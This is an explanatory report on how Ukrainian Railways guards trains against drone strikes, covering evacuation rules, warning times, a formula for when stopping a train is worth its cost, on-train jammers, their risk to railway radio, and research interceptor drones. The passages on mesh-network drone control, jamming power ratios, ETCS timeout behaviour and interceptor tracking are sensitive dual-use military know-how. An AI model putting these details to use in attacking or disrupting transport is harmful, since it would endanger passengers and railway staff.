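The driver sounds three long signals to end an evacuation. The manager tells the driver to go only after the conductors have reported, carriage by carriage, that everyone is back, according to Novyny.LIVE's *Эвакуация в поездах УЗ*.

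### From sirens to circles

An air-raid siren covers a whole region and could once stop any train in it. By April 2026 the railway was instead evacuating a train when a Shahed-type drone came within 50 km, according to Inshe TV's *«Укрзалізниця» змінила алгоритм евакуації пасажирів через дронові атаки* (2026). The Kyiv Independent reported a different rule in the spring, under which a train stops if a drone could reach it within 20 minutes. The two rules match only for a drone flying at 150 km/h.

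By September the radius had doubled. Screens in the command centre now show a 100 km circle around each drone, and the railway evacuates trains inside it until the drone moves away, according to Ubiratã Online's *Medo e interrupções para passageiros de trens na Ucrânia* (2026), which summarises a BBC report. Faster drones probably explain the change. The table shows how long a drone flying straight at a train would take to reach it from each distance. The propeller drone's speed of 180 km/h is an assumption, and the top speed of 600 km/h comes from The Irish Times' *Dangers on a train* (2026).

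| Drone | Flight time from 50 km | Flight time from 100 km |
|---|---|---|
| Propeller, 180 km/h | 17 minutes | 33 minutes |
| Jet, 350 km/h | 9 minutes | 17 minutes |
| Jet, 600 km/h | 5 minutes | 10 minutes |

A larger circle gives more warning but means stopping many more trains. Doubling the radius quadruples the area, from about 7,900 to 31,400 square kilometres, and about 20 of the larger circles would cover all of Ukraine. Ukrainian air defence counted 127 drone attacks on the night of one strike near Odesa in August, according to cash.ch's *Russische Drohne kracht in Passagierzug nach Odessa*. Many of the circles would have overlapped, but stopping every train inside them might have left few running.

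Rules that took effect on 18 September leave more to judgement. RBC-Ukraine's *В УЗ пояснили нові правила роботи залізниці під час тривог* describes their two levels of alert. At the yellow level, trains keep running, passengers board as usual, and people at stations decide for themselves whether to take shelter. At the red level, departures and boarding stop and everyone at a station must go to a shelter. The railway decides separately about each train already on the way, using what its monitoring teams know about the drones nearby, rather than stopping them all automatically.

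For moving trains, this largely formalised existing practice. Chief executive Pertsovskyi had already said in the spring that trains stopped when the risk was substantial, not merely because a region was under alert, according to 24 Kanal's *Зупинка потягів під час тривоги*. The rules for stations are stricter, but they rely on people obeying them. On 29 October a jet drone hit a platform in Dnipro and killed 15 people waiting for a local train. The railway told The Irish Times that the attack was so deadly because people had not left the platform as instructed.

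### Why passengers must walk 200 metres

Getting out of the carriage matters because the train is usually the target. A direct hit bends the metal, starts a very hot fire and releases toxic fumes, and the people inside may be unable to get out. Standing beside the train is not much safer, because a drone that misses can still kill people nearby. On 3 March a drone aimed at an evacuated Dnipro–Kovel train landed a few metres from the locomotive, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Russia continues to escalate drone attacks on passenger trains, railway infrastructure* (2026).

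In March the railway told passengers to move at least 5 to 15 metres from the rails and lie face down. It raised the recommended distance to 100 metres in April and to 200 by September. If fragments fly out evenly in all directions, the number that hit a person falls with the square of the distance. On that simple assumption, someone at 200 metres would be hit by a quarter as many fragments as someone at 100 metres, and less than 1% as many as someone at 15 metres. Air resistance, trees and uneven ground should reduce the danger further.

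A full carriage can empty in seven to eight minutes if all goes well. Braking adds a minute, and the last passenger needs more than three minutes to walk 200 metres across a dark field, assuming a pace of one metre per second. The total is about 12 minutes. A propeller drone at 180 km/h covers 36 km in that time, so a 50 km trigger leaves some margin. A jet drone at 600 km/h covers 120 km, so if it heads straight for the train, even the 100 km circle doesn't leave enough time for everyone to reach a safe distance.

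Passengers often stop much closer to the train. Focus described photographs of a Dnipro–Kyiv train halted on 19 September, which showed people standing beside it and one sitting on the rails in front of the locomotive. Bushes lined both sides of the railway, 5 to 10 metres away, so some passengers may not have seen an easy way out. Most evacuations end without a strike, and passengers on their third evacuation of the night may reasonably doubt that they need to walk so far.

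### What warning the trains had

On 13 August, a train carrying about 340 passengers, including 67 children, was approaching Buialyk station in the Odesa region when the driver announced a stop and evacuation. The train manager told Human Rights Watch that the explosion came about 50 seconds later, before the train had fully stopped. It killed the driver and his assistant but injured no passengers. The monitoring team had detected the drone, but an alarm this late still counts as a false negative.

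Later that month, the monitoring team warned a Zhytomyr–Odesa train early enough for it to stop on the open line and for all 593 passengers and the crew to get off. A jet-powered Shahed-type drone then hit the locomotive, and nobody was hurt, according to UNN's *In Odesa region, a "Shahed" attacked a passenger train*. The evacuation almost certainly saved the crew. The passengers would probably have survived on board, as everyone in the carriages did when a drone hit a locomotive on 13 August, but the evacuation would have saved many more people if the drone had hit a carriage. A strike on a train with about 290 passengers in the Kharkiv region on 27 January, the day before the railway introduced extra safety measures, set carriages on fire and killed at least five people.

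The strike at Yahodyn on 13 September followed a longer warning. ABP Live reports that a drone hit the locomotive of a Kyiv–Warsaw passenger train 2 km from the Polish border, about 15 minutes after the railway had evacuated the train, and that nobody was injured. Human Rights Watch, however, says the locomotive belonged to a fuel train. A diplomatic train carrying the former British prime minister Boris Johnson and other officials had left the station ahead of schedule, and the Ukrainian authorities believe it was the intended target. Russia said it had attacked a route used to supply weapons. If the Ukrainian account is right, a prediction based only on the intended target would have missed the train that was hit.

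All three trains that drones hit on 8 September also had a warning. The railway stopped the Kyiv–Sumy train at a station and evacuated its 90 passengers and the crew before two drones struck, and it reported no injuries, according to Fakty's *РФ двічі вдарила дронами по потягу Київ — Суми* (2026). It also stopped a Dnipro–Zaporizhzhia train and led the passengers to a mobile shelter nearby. The strike killed a conductor who had gone back to the train after the evacuation order, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Внаслідок атаки на регіональний поїзд Дніпро-Запоріжжя загинула провідниця*.

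The third was a suburban diesel train in the Sumy region. It stopped and its passengers got off in time, but some stayed too close and were wounded by fragments, according to the news report *Атаки на поїзди*. The regional governor announced the next day that two women, aged 60 and 79, had died in hospital. KP.UA's *Дві жінки померли в лікарні після атаки РФ на потяг* places the women on the Kyiv–Sumy train, but they were probably on the diesel train, since the railway reported wounded passengers only from that one.

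The three deaths on 8 September therefore happened after the monitoring teams had given their warning. An earlier alarm might have given the diesel train's passengers more time to walk away, but it would not have stopped a conductor from going back. A better sensor can't prevent that, but a shelter by the line or a conductor who leads people well away from the train might.

### Hundreds of stops for every strike

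On the night before 17 September, the monitoring centre ordered passenger trains to stop 111 times. Shevchenko wrote in a post quoted by KP.UA's *Укрзалізниця за ніч понад 100 разів зупиняла поїзди через загрозу обстрілів РФ* that each train faced a direct threat or was about to enter an area a drone could reach. Nobody on the railway died that night. A drone hit the station at Berestyn before dawn, but passengers and staff were already in a shelter.

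Shevchenko told Human Rights Watch that during September the railway evacuated passengers from 15 trains shortly before drones hit them. Dividing this by the 5,831 evacuated trains gives a rough chance of a strike:

15 / 5,831 = 0.26%, or about 1 in 390

Some of the other 99.74% may have been false positives, but most probably weren't, because a hostile drone usually was present. It may have been flying to another target, such as a power station, or it may have crashed or been stopped by air defences or jamming before it got near the train. The sensors had correctly detected a hostile drone, but whether it would hit the train depended on a choice that the pilot might not yet have made. Pilots have attacked trains that they noticed on the way to other targets, so monitoring teams can't safely ignore a drone just because it appears to be heading elsewhere.

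The 0.26% is an average over very different situations. A train with a drone circling above it is in far more danger than one at the edge of a 100 km circle with the drone flying away. The count of 15 also excludes any trains that drones hit before anyone could get off. The average still helps in checking whether the railway's policy is roughly sensible, but that also requires knowing how serious the downsides of a stop are.

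### When a stop is worth its cost

Let *p* be the chance that a drone hits the train, *L* the loss if it hits a moving train with everyone aboard, and *C* the loss caused by stopping. Let *r* be the share of *L* that stopping and evacuating avoids if the drone hits.

If the train keeps going, the expected loss is:

pL

If it stops, the railway pays the cost of the stop for certain and may still suffer the part of the loss that evacuation doesn't prevent:

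C + p(1 − r)L

Stopping is better when the second amount is smaller than the first. Subtracting p(1 − r)L from both sides leaves C < prL, so the railway should stop the train if:

**p > C / (rL)**

The threshold for stopping a train is lower when a strike would do more harm or an evacuation would be more effective, and higher when stopping would do more harm. Stopping can be justified even when a strike is unlikely.

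Suppose, for illustration, that an ordinary half-hour evacuation costs 1 unit and that a strike on a full moving train is as bad as 2,000 such evacuations. Suppose too that evacuation avoids 80% of the loss. The remaining 20% covers the damaged locomotive, people who stayed too close and the blocked line. All these numbers are hypothetical. The threshold is then:

1 / (0.8 × 2,000) = 0.0625%, or 1 in 1,600

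With these numbers, the railway was right on the whole to stop trains in September, even though drones hit only one in 390 of them (0.26%). That average is about four times the threshold of one in 1,600, below which stopping trains would no longer have been justified. But the rule applies to each train separately, and hundreds of the stops could still have been for trains in almost no danger. Judging trains one by one at the red level should help to identify those stops.

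The result depends heavily on *L*. If a strike were only 200 times as bad as a stop, the chance of a strike would have to be at least 0.625% to justify stopping, and the average September stop would not have been worth it. Very few people would set *L* that low for a train with 300 passengers, but the decision is harder for an empty freight train with a crew of two. A locomotive that takes years to replace and a driver who takes more than a year to train both count towards the loss.

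*C* also includes more than the half hour that passengers lose in an evacuation. The Straits Times' *Harassed by Russian drones, Ukraine's trains keep on rolling* describes a Dnipro–Odesa journey with eight evacuations of about 30 minutes each. The train arrived only 80 minutes late, presumably because the timetable had slack, but delays of 5 to 12 hours are not unusual on that route. LB.ua's *Поїзди Укрзалізниці знову затримуються через російські атаки* (2026) reports that the train from Mykolaiv to Kyiv was running more than 16 and a half hours late on 21 September, although damage from strikes may have caused part of that delay. Late passenger trains also hold up the freight trains behind them.

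Evacuations can also kill people. Dovhanyuk reported that an oncoming train hit a conductor in the Odesa region in March after she got off a halted train. The railway now tells passengers to leave on the side the conductor indicates and to keep off the neighbouring tracks. Stopping traffic on those tracks would be safer, but it would delay more trains and raise *C* again.

### Winter and jet drones

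Stops are riskier in winter, when temperatures in Ukraine can fall to −20 °C and passengers may have to wait in deep snow. Vovk told The Kyiv Independent that a long stop in open country is an inconvenience in summer but can become dangerous in freezing weather, especially for children and elderly people. The longest halt in September lasted six and a half hours.

Jet drones reduce *r* because fewer people can get clear before the drone arrives. The table varies the hypothetical numbers to show both effects, with *L* fixed at 2,000.

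| Situation | Cost of a stop, C | Share of loss avoided, r | Stop if the chance of a strike exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild weather, propeller drone | 1 | 0.8 | 0.0625% (1 in 1,600) |
| Mild weather, jet drone | 1 | 0.4 | 0.125% (1 in 800) |
| Freezing night, propeller drone | 4 | 0.8 | 0.25% (1 in 400) |
| Freezing night, jet drone | 4 | 0.4 | 0.5% (1 in 200) |

On a freezing night, September's average chance would barely justify stopping a train for propeller drones, and would not justify stopping one for jet drones. The railway would then have to be more selective about when to stop trains, which jet drones also make harder.

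A slow drone gives the monitoring team time to watch it. If an evacuation takes 12 minutes and a propeller drone is 33 minutes away, the team can wait 21 minutes before giving the order, and by then the drone may have turned away. A jet drone at 600 km/h leaves no time to wait, so the team has to act on a much vaguer estimate of *p*. Oleh Holovashchenko, who runs the railway's passenger services, described this change in the Deutsche Welle report republished by ABP Live. He said the railway used to wait longer before stopping trains, but now makes more precautionary stops and tries not to send trains into dangerous areas at all.

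Faster drones will therefore probably cause more stops without a strike, even if the sensors and the monitoring teams are as good as before. The number of such stops is a poor measure of detection quality unless one also knows how fast the drones were and how much time the team had.

The railway can reduce the harm that stops themselves cause. Holovashchenko told AFP, as reported in iDNES.cz's *Každá cesta může být bojem o život. Ruské drony zaměřují ukrajinské železnice*, that it plans precautionary stops in winter during which passengers could stay on board. That would remove most of the danger from the cold, but also most of the protection if a drone comes. If it brought *C* back down to 1 but cut *r* to 0.1, the threshold would be 0.5%, higher than for a full evacuation on a freezing night with propeller drones. Staying on board makes more sense if the train waits outside the drone's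 range, because the stop then lowers the chance of a strike.

A heated shelter beside the line makes waiting less dangerous and protects people better than a field does. The monitoring centres have maps of the shelters along each route, and dispatchers try to stop trains near them, though this isn't always possible. Officials told The Irish Times that they are installing hundreds of mobile shelters, starting with the most important places that lack other cover.

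### Is a halted train an easier target?

The formula so far assumes that stopping does not change the chance of a strike, but stopping might increase it. A drone with no camera can fly only to fixed coordinates, so it could hit a halted train but would be very unlikely to hit a moving one. Even a pilot with live video has more time to aim at a halted train. The train manager told Human Rights Watch that flight data for the 13 August attack showed one drone circling before it hit a locomotive. Stopping also keeps a train in the area when it might otherwise have left.

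Drones have hit several halted trains more than once. Two drones struck the Kyiv–Sumy train on 8 September. A second drone hit the Dnipro–Zaporizhzhia train about half an hour after the first, while firefighters were still fighting the fire. On 13 August, hours after the original attack, a drone hit the replacement locomotive sent to pull the damaged train away. The monitoring team had twice warned the workers, who took cover under nearby trees.

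Russian drones can now hit moving trains fairly consistently, so staying in motion protects a train less than it used to. According to Inshe TV, Sergii Leshchenko, a member of the railway's supervisory board, said that continuing towards the threat and perhaps burning in the carriage was worse than the inconvenience of getting off. That seems right for a train heading towards the drone, but a train already leaving the area might be safer if it keeps going.

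The strike figures don't show whether stopping makes trains safer, because the rate of 1 in 390 applies only to trains that had stopped. A fair comparison would also need the rate for trains that kept moving under a similar threat. If stopping doubles the risk of being hit, for example, the same trains would have faced a risk of about 1 in 780 had they kept moving.

The formula can at least show how much it matters. If stopping makes a strike *k* times as likely, the expected loss from a stop becomes C + kp(1 − r)L, and the railway should stop the train if:

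p > C / (L × [1 − k(1 − r)])

When *r* is 0.8, a stop that doubles the chance of a strike raises the hypothetical mild-weather threshold only from 0.0625% to 0.083%. Stopping is never worthwhile if it makes a strike at least five times as likely. When *r* is 0.4, as for the jet drone, the limit falls to 1.7 times. A stop that leaves too little time to get people off could therefore put them in more danger than driving on.

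## Jammers on Ukrainian trains

Some Ukrainian trains now carry jammers meant to cut the link between a drone and its pilot. In August 2026 the Ukrainian company Unwave donated its SHATRO COUNTER-MESH system to Ukrainian Railways, according to Militarnyi's *Unwave Gives Mesh-Network Anti-Drone EW Systems to Ukrainian Railways* (2026). Railway workers had been trying out the first units since the end of June. The system targets the radio networks that let Russian pilots steer Shahed-type drones at trains far from the front.

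### How a mesh network reaches a moving train

To hit a moving train, a pilot needs live video from the drone and a way to send it commands. A direct radio link provides both only up to about 100 to 120 km, partly because the Earth's curve gets in the way. A standard approximation for the longest possible link between two antennas, with their heights in metres, is:

distance in km = 4.12 × (√height 1 + √height 2)

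An antenna 10 metres above the ground can reach a drone at an altitude of 500 metres from about 105 km away, but it can reach one at 100 metres from only about 54 km. Satellite links avoid this limit, but Pertsovskyi told The Kyiv Independent that restrictions on Russia's use of Starlink had considerably reduced the area in which pilots could hunt trains.

A mesh network gets around the limit with relays. Each drone carries a modem that passes on data for the others, so a command can travel from drone to drone. If a drone in the chain crashes, the data take another route. Euromaidan Press' *Russian drones build self-healing relay chains using Chinese tech* cites the defence ministry adviser Serhiy Beskrestnov, who said the modems come from China, cost about $7,000 each and can form links of 100 km or more. He said the network could still relay data after losing 80% of its drones, though this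 must depend on whether the remaining drones are within range of each other.

Relays can also stand on a roof or balcony with an internet connection. Inshe TV's *Полювання на поїзди* (2026), which summarises a Politico report, says Pertsovskyi stated that Russia now uses antennas and relays in Belarus to reach western Ukraine. Shahed-type drones turn slowly, but a pilot can steer one towards a train from behind.

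### The last kilometre

A jammer has to drown out the nearest relay at the drone's own receiver. If the antennas are similar and nothing blocks either signal, the ratio between the two is:

jamming / signal = (jammer power / relay power) × (distance to relay / distance to jammer)²

At the drone, the signal from a 50-watt jammer 1 km away is 6,250 times as strong as that from a 20-watt relay 50 km away. If the relay is another drone only 2 km away, the jamming is just 10 times as strong. The modems also change frequency. If the jammer has to cover a band ten times as wide as the signal, only a tenth of its power overlaps the signal, so the ratio in the second case falls to 1 and the link might survive. Drones flying close together are therefore much harder to cut off than a single one.

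Unwave says its system detected drones with mesh modems at 500 to 1,500 metres and can break their links at up to 1,000 metres. The table shows how much time these distances leave at the drone speeds used earlier.

| Drone and train | Time to impact from 1,500 m | Time to impact from 1,000 m |
|---|---|---|
| Propeller drone at 180 km/h, halted train | 30 seconds | 20 seconds |
| Propeller drone chasing a train at 100 km/h | 68 seconds | 45 seconds |
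| Jet drone at 600 km/h, halted train | 9 seconds | 6 seconds |
| Jet drone chasing a train at 100 km/h | 11 seconds | 7 seconds |

Nobody has time to examine an alarm and approve jamming against a jet drone, so the jammer must run all the time or start automatically. Earlier detection would help, but Beskrestnov said a drone may switch its modem on only near the target, and until then a radio receiver has no signal to detect.

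A drone's programming determines what it does after losing the signal. Some drones fly on and others turn back to where they last had a signal, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Electronic warfare in Ukraine, explained* (2026). A drone that flies straight on will often miss a moving train, which covers 28 metres a second at 100 km/h, unless the drone is following the train along straight track. It could still hit a halted train, so stopping to evacuate people reduces the jammer's benefit.

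Long trains need more than one jammer. If a 600-metre freight train has a jammer only on its locomotive, a drone coming from behind enters the jammed area just 400 metres from the last wagon. Beskrestnov said in March that long trains need equipment at both ends, and that protecting every train within 30 to 60 km of the front would take dozens of jamming modules per train, according to Ekonomichna Pravda's *Радник міністра оборони розповів, наскільки поїзди захищені засобами РЕБ* (2026).

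### Only the maker's account

All the public evidence on how well SHATRO COUNTER-MESH works comes from Unwave. The company says that Russian drones changed course when they entered the system's range. Jamming might explain this, but pilots also change course on purpose, and Unwave gives no figures for drones, equipped trains or strikes. In an article that relies on the company, Militarnyi also reports that Ukrainian Railways officially confirmed the system's high effectiveness, but it names no official and gives no figures.

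Unwave says that its equipment was the only system to jam a drone at Baltic Trust 26, a NATO exercise in Latvia in May. The drone lost control and fell, according to LB.ua. Unwave tested several jammers there, but jamming one drone in an exercise is weak evidence that they would stop mesh-linked drones attacking a train.

Beskrestnov said in March that existing measures had saved a great many trains, but that he could not give details. His statement predates the SHATRO trial and covers other defences too. By mid-September the railway was losing 37 to 40 locomotives a month, according to Inshe TV. Most of those locomotives may not have had a jammer, so the losses don't show that the jammers failed.

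A convincing test would have to compare many trains with and without jammers under similar threats. In September, drones hit about one in 390 evacuated trains. To show with 95% confidence that jammers at least halved that rate, the railway would need about 2,340 (3 × 780) similarly threatened journeys by equipped trains without a strike.

Oleksandr Karpyuk, a sergeant in a Ukrainian drone battalion, said that putting a jamming generator on a carriage roof is not enough, according to 112.ua's *Protection of Trains from Drones*. He thinks jamming a modern drone modem takes several vehicles and a team that first works out how the modem changes frequency. A system built for one known type of modem may need less, but only until Russia changes the modem. A Ukrainian officer told The Kyiv Independent that his unit's ability to bring down a type of drone can disappear overnight.

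### Drones with no link to cut

Jammers can't stop a drone steered through an optical fibre, because it has no radio control signal to block. According to *20% to 70%* (Vivdych, 2026), these drones now make up 70% of the drones Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about a fifth. The figure is for Ukrainian drones, but it shows how quickly an army can switch to fibre. The cable limits the drones' range, so they mainly threaten railway lines near the front.

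On some Geran drones, the Russian versions of the Shahed, the pilot selects a target in the video and onboard software then steers the drone towards it, even if jamming cuts the link. Beskrestnov said that many FPV drones and the Lancet, a smaller Russian attack drone, can also lock on to a target.

The distance at which the software locks on therefore matters. In the image from a high-definition drone camera with a 60-degree field of view, a 200-metre train seen side-on from 2 km fills about 170 of the 1,920 pixels across, which is probably enough for software to follow. A drone that locked on at that distance would no longer need its pilot by the time it came within the jammer's 1,000-metre range.

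Jamming satellite navigation is also becoming less useful. Ukrainian military intelligence has found a system on a recent Geran-4 that keeps the drone on its route by comparing the ground below with stored images. This helps the drone reach a station or bridge without a radio signal. The main argument for physical interception is that a net or a collision works however the drone is steered.

### What jamming can do to the railway

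Trains use radio too. The European Railway Agency's *Degraded situations (DEG)*, part of a handbook for drivers, sets out what happens on ETCS lines when voice or data links fail. *Space Weather Impacts on Railway Systems* (Patterson and Wild, 2026) describes the effects of disturbed satellite signals. *Oral Reply by Minister for Transport Chee Hong Tat to Parliamentary Questions* (Singapore Ministry of Transport, 2025) explains how a radio-controlled metro reacts to such disruptions.

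| What uses radio | What happens when the signal is lost |
|---|---|
| Calls between driver and signaller | The train may continue if they have another way to talk; otherwise it goes to the nearest place where staff can repair the radio or replace the vehicle |
| ETCS, where limits arrive by radio | After a set time, the train makes an emergency stop, brakes normally or does nothing, depending on national settings |
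| Radio-controlled metro | The train brakes to a halt, and trains near it stop too |
| Satellite positioning | Some high-speed trains lose tilt control and have to slow down |

On ETCS lines, a train that brakes normally can continue if a new message arrives before it stops. If it stops first, the driver needs the signaller's permission to move, which also requires a working link. ETCS finds a train's position mainly from transponders between the rails and the distance travelled since the last one, so losing satellite signals would not normally stop the train. US train control depends more on satellites. *Railroads as Cyber-Physical Systems* (Athar, Kamal and colleagues, 2026) points out that false satellite signals can be worse than none, because they may corrupt the positions and times used to control trains or close level crossings.

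Athar and colleagues describe a stop caused by jamming as safe in the short term, though it reduces capacity. That is true of an ordinary radio fault, but if a drone is approaching, the jammer could halt the train in the drone's path. If the jamming also covered the voice radio, it could block the order to evacuate.

The danger is probably smaller in Ukraine than it would be in Germany, because Ukrainian main lines mostly rely on an older system that sends signal codes through the rails, which a radio jammer would not affect. A trouble-free trial there would therefore not show that the same jammer is safe on a line where trains receive ETCS limits by radio.

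### Interference that stopped metro trains

On 1 November 2012, interference repeatedly halted several trains on the Shekou line of the Shenzhen metro in southern China between 8:15 and 9:30 am (Huang and Shi, 2012, *Metro disruption leads to calls to ban Wi-Fi on train*). The line controlled its trains by radio in the same 2.4 GHz band as Wi-Fi. The operator suspected passengers' portable Wi-Fi routers, which connect to the internet through the 3G mobile network, so it shut off 3G on two lines for 24 hours as a test (Chen and He, *Shenzhen Metro shuts off 3G service for a day*).

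According to Interference Technology, the operator came to believe that the routers had triggered the emergency brakes, and it planned to seek its own frequency. But the operator had not reached a final conclusion when Huang and Shi wrote, and operators in Shanghai and Beijing said they had never had this problem with the same type of train control. The routers are only the likely cause of the well-documented stoppages.

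In 2016, Singapore's Circle Line had a case that is better understood and much closer to a jammer on a train. Faulty signalling hardware on one train, PV46, sent out stray signals that cut off nearby trains from the trackside equipment, and their emergency brakes came on. Singapore's transport authority thought it very likely that PV46 had also caused about 200 losses of communication, more than 30 a day, between 28 August and 2 September, according to Coconuts' *A train with faulty signalling hardware was the reason* (2016).

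The fault was hard to find because its source kept moving. GovTech's *Rogue Train along the Circle Line MRT* (2016) describes how government data scientists plotted each incident by time and place. Many of the points lay on straight lines, as they would for a train moving along the route. The source, train PV46, had affected trains behind it and trains going the other way. A railway with jammers on its trains should record when each one transmits, or it may have similar trouble tracing faults.

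### When a false alarm starts the jammer

Unwave already sells the parts for automatic jamming. Its Bashur receiver can detect an FPV drone up to 2 km away and send a signal that starts a jammer, according to LB.ua. Its Pastka software works out a drone's direction and type of radio link, then switches on the jammers in manual or automatic mode, according to Militarnyi's *UNWAVE Develops Pastka System for Smart Control of EW Equipment*. It is unclear which mode the trains use.

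An automatic jammer would cause interference with every false alarm, which could stop several trains at once on a line controlled by radio. In February 2025, a signalling fault cut one Circle Line train's contact with the trackside equipment, and 17 trains had to stop. They started moving again after five minutes, although normal service took longer to return. If each false alarm had the same effect, ten a day would delay trains by a total of at least 850 minutes, or about 14 hours, not counting the queues behind them. Almost all alarms over a peacetime railway would be false, so the jammer could easily cause more disruption than the drones.

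A jammer can also prevent the receiver beside it from detecting drone signals. The system then cannot detect whether the drone has left, so it has to pause jamming to check, and any false alarm during the pause starts the jamming again.

### Narrower beams, shorter bursts

Jammers can target particular directions and frequencies instead of covering all of them. LB.ua describes the Shatro family as creating an all-round dome, but other makers are moving towards aimed systems. According to 24 Kanal, the Ai-Petri jammer from the Ukrainian company Storkway first looks for a signal, then transmits a pattern chosen to match it through antennas that each cover about 45 degrees. A beam aimed up at a high drone would largely miss equipment on the ground, but one aimed at a low drone following the train would point back along the railway, towards the next train.

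Choosing the right frequency probably helps more. The Russian modems that Beskrestnov described work at 1,300 to 1,500 MHz. Europe's railway radio, GSM-R, uses frequencies around 900 MHz, the main civilian GPS signal is at 1,575 MHz, and the Shenzhen metro used 2.4 GHz. Jamming confined to the modems' band would avoid all three, although satellite signals are so weak that even slight leakage could overpower them. TAF Industries, another Ukrainian maker, is developing a remote control that switches on jammers for the frequency military specialists have identified, according to Censor.net's *Ukrainian company TAF Industries presents new and upgraded EW systems*. Choosing the frequency would no longer prevent interference if Russia moved its modems into a band that trains use.

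When the bands do overlap, jamming in short bursts can avoid triggering the train's brakes. The European Railway Agency lists T_NVCONTACT as the ETCS timer for the longest acceptable gap between safe radio messages. Suppose the timer is 40 seconds and messages normally arrive every 5 seconds. Jamming for less than 35 seconds should not trigger the brakes. A propeller drone takes 20 seconds to cover the last 1,000 metres to a halted train, so one burst could last the whole approach. Catching a moving train from that distance takes 45 seconds, which is longer than a burst can safely last. Pausing the jamming to let a message through would also give the pilot a chance to reconnect.

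If the law allows a railway to use jammers, it could reasonably let software jam automatically in bands that no train uses, after testing the equipment beside its own radios. In bands that trains use, automatic jamming makes sense only where hostile drones are common enough that most alarms are real.

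## Project SCOUT: how an interceptor drone finds and follows its target

Physical interception also works against drones that have no radio link to jam. To stop one, an interceptor drone has to find a small moving object and steer into its path. *Project SCOUT* (Yousuf, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes a research interceptor from Drexel University that does both with its own camera and computer. The paper explains each step from image to flight command, so SCOUT is a good example of how interceptor drones work. But the drone has flown only indoors, at about walking pace, and the tests avoided collisions.

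### From camera image to flight command

SCOUT's computer runs a neural network that draws a box around anything it classifies as a drone and gives the box a confidence score. The team trained the network on about 184,000 images from four public collections, then on 3,494 images of the DJI Neo, the small drone that served as the attacker. The extra training raised a standard accuracy score on other images of the Neo from 0.878 to 0.955. Defenders can't count on having images of an attacker's drone to train on, so the lower score is probably the better guide to accuracy on an unfamiliar drone.

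If images arrive faster than the network can process them, the software keeps only the newest, because an old image would send the interceptor to where the target used to be.

A program called ByteTrack then links the detections into a sensor track. It first tries to match boxes that score at least 0.50 with the target's expected position, and then tries boxes that score as little as 0.06. A blurred drone may get a very low score for a few frames, and a stricter system would lose it. The low threshold also lets in more false positives, so a final filter removes implausible jumps. It rejects a box if both of these are true:

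distance moved > 2 × diagonal of the last accepted box

score ≤ best score in the last 10 frames

If the last box was 0.03 of the image wide and 0.04 high, its diagonal is 0.05 and the limit is 0.10. If the next box is 0.12 away and the best recent score was 0.80, the filter rejects the box at a score of 0.70 but accepts it at 0.85.

The controller turns the position of the accepted box into a speed. Counting movement to the right as positive, the rule is:

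error = horizontal position of the box − 0.5

sideways speed = P × error + D × rate of change of the error

P and D are constants that set how strongly the interceptor reacts. The first term moves it towards the target's side of the image, and the second reacts to how quickly the target is moving across the image. The same rule controls vertical speed. The software ignores very small errors, which would otherwise make the interceptor jitter. In the tests, it limited speed to 1.6 metres per second sideways and 2.0 vertically. After half a second without a valid detection, the software clears the target from memory and commands a speed of zero.

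SCOUT moves sideways and up and down, like a goalkeeper, to stay between the attacker and whatever it is protecting. It doesn't turn or fly forward.

### About a minute without a false positive

The team flew SCOUT in a space 20 metres by 40 and 5 metres high, while a person piloted the Neo towards the protected side. They ran several trials but give detailed figures for one flight of 104.5 seconds. The detector reported the target in 3,065 of 3,326 messages, or 92.2%. The missing 7.8% adds up to about 8 seconds, but the paper does not show how the misses were spread over the flight. Scattered single-frame misses would hardly matter, whereas one gap of 8 seconds would lose the target completely.

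A separate test on 1,827 images shows what each piece of software contributed.

| Software | Detections | False positives |
|---|---|---|
| Detector alone | 1,195 | 30 |
| Detector and ByteTrack | 1,195 | 30 |
| Detector, ByteTrack and jump filter | 1,164 | 0 |

The filter removed all 30 false positives and only one real detection. ByteTrack did not change either count. At the flight's average of 31.8 messages a second, the 1,827 images cover only about 57 seconds, and so short a period without false positives is weak evidence. By the rule of three used earlier for ground sensors, it is compatible with a true rate of up to about three false positives a minute. The hall also had no birds or trees, which the detector might mistake for a drone.

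During 40 seconds of manoeuvring, the target was typically off-centre by 13.4% of the image's width and 10.7% of its height. Assuming the camera has a 90-degree horizontal field of view, the image is 10 metres wide at a distance of 5 metres, so the sideways error would be about 1.3 metres. That is accurate enough to keep a drone in view but not to hit a small one reliably.

Yousuf and colleagues acknowledge that they have no blocking rate, no outdoor tests and no tests against an autonomous attacker. The test speeds also limit what a goalkeeper can cover:

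reach to each side = sideways speed × distance at detection / attacker's speed

If SCOUT detected an FPV drone 100 metres away, flying towards it at 30 metres per second, SCOUT would have 3.3 seconds before the drone reached it and could move 5.3 metres to either side in that time. An interceptor that moved sideways at 15 metres per second could cover 50 metres to either side, ignoring the time it needs to accelerate, so a 200-metre train would still need two.

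### BeeHive's requirements for latency and accuracy

*BeeHive* (Haldrup, 2026), a master's thesis at Aalborg University in Denmark, describes a lighter goalkeeper interceptor. Its camera chip runs the detector, so the accompanying computer can be a Raspberry Pi that weighs about 10 grams. Haldrup trained the detector on about 5,000 images collected in the field and developed the system over more than 100 logged flights. The system met five of its eight requirements in full. The table compares most of those requirements with the closest figures for SCOUT.

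| | BeeHive's requirement | SCOUT's result |
|---|---|---|
| Detection range | At least 20 m in daylight | Flown in a 20 × 40 m space |
| Detection rate | At least 15 a second | 31.8 messages a second in flight |
| False positives | At most 1 a minute with no drone present | 0 in 1,827 images |
| Longest loss of the target | 1 second, at up to 15 m/s | Not reported; target cleared after 0.5 seconds |
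| Finding it again | Within 2 seconds of its return to view | Not reported |
| Position accuracy | Within 2 m, predicted half a second ahead | Typically 13.4% of image width from the centre |
| Starting to move | Facing the target within 1.5 seconds | Not reported; image processing takes 0.02 seconds |

Haldrup derives these limits from how far a target can move in the time allowed. At 15 detections a second, for example, a drone flying at 15 metres per second moves one metre between updates.

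A system could meet every requirement and still arrive too late. A drone flying at 15 metres per second covers the minimum detection range of 20 metres in 1.3 seconds, but the interceptor may take 1.5 seconds just to turn towards it. If the interceptor loses the drone and takes 2 seconds to find it again, the drone flies 30 metres in that time. Haldrup notes that FPV drones in combat regularly exceed 30 metres per second, which would more than halve the time they take to cover these distances. A railway that buys interceptors should therefore also set a limit on the total time from detection to contact.

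### Locating a drone from distance alone

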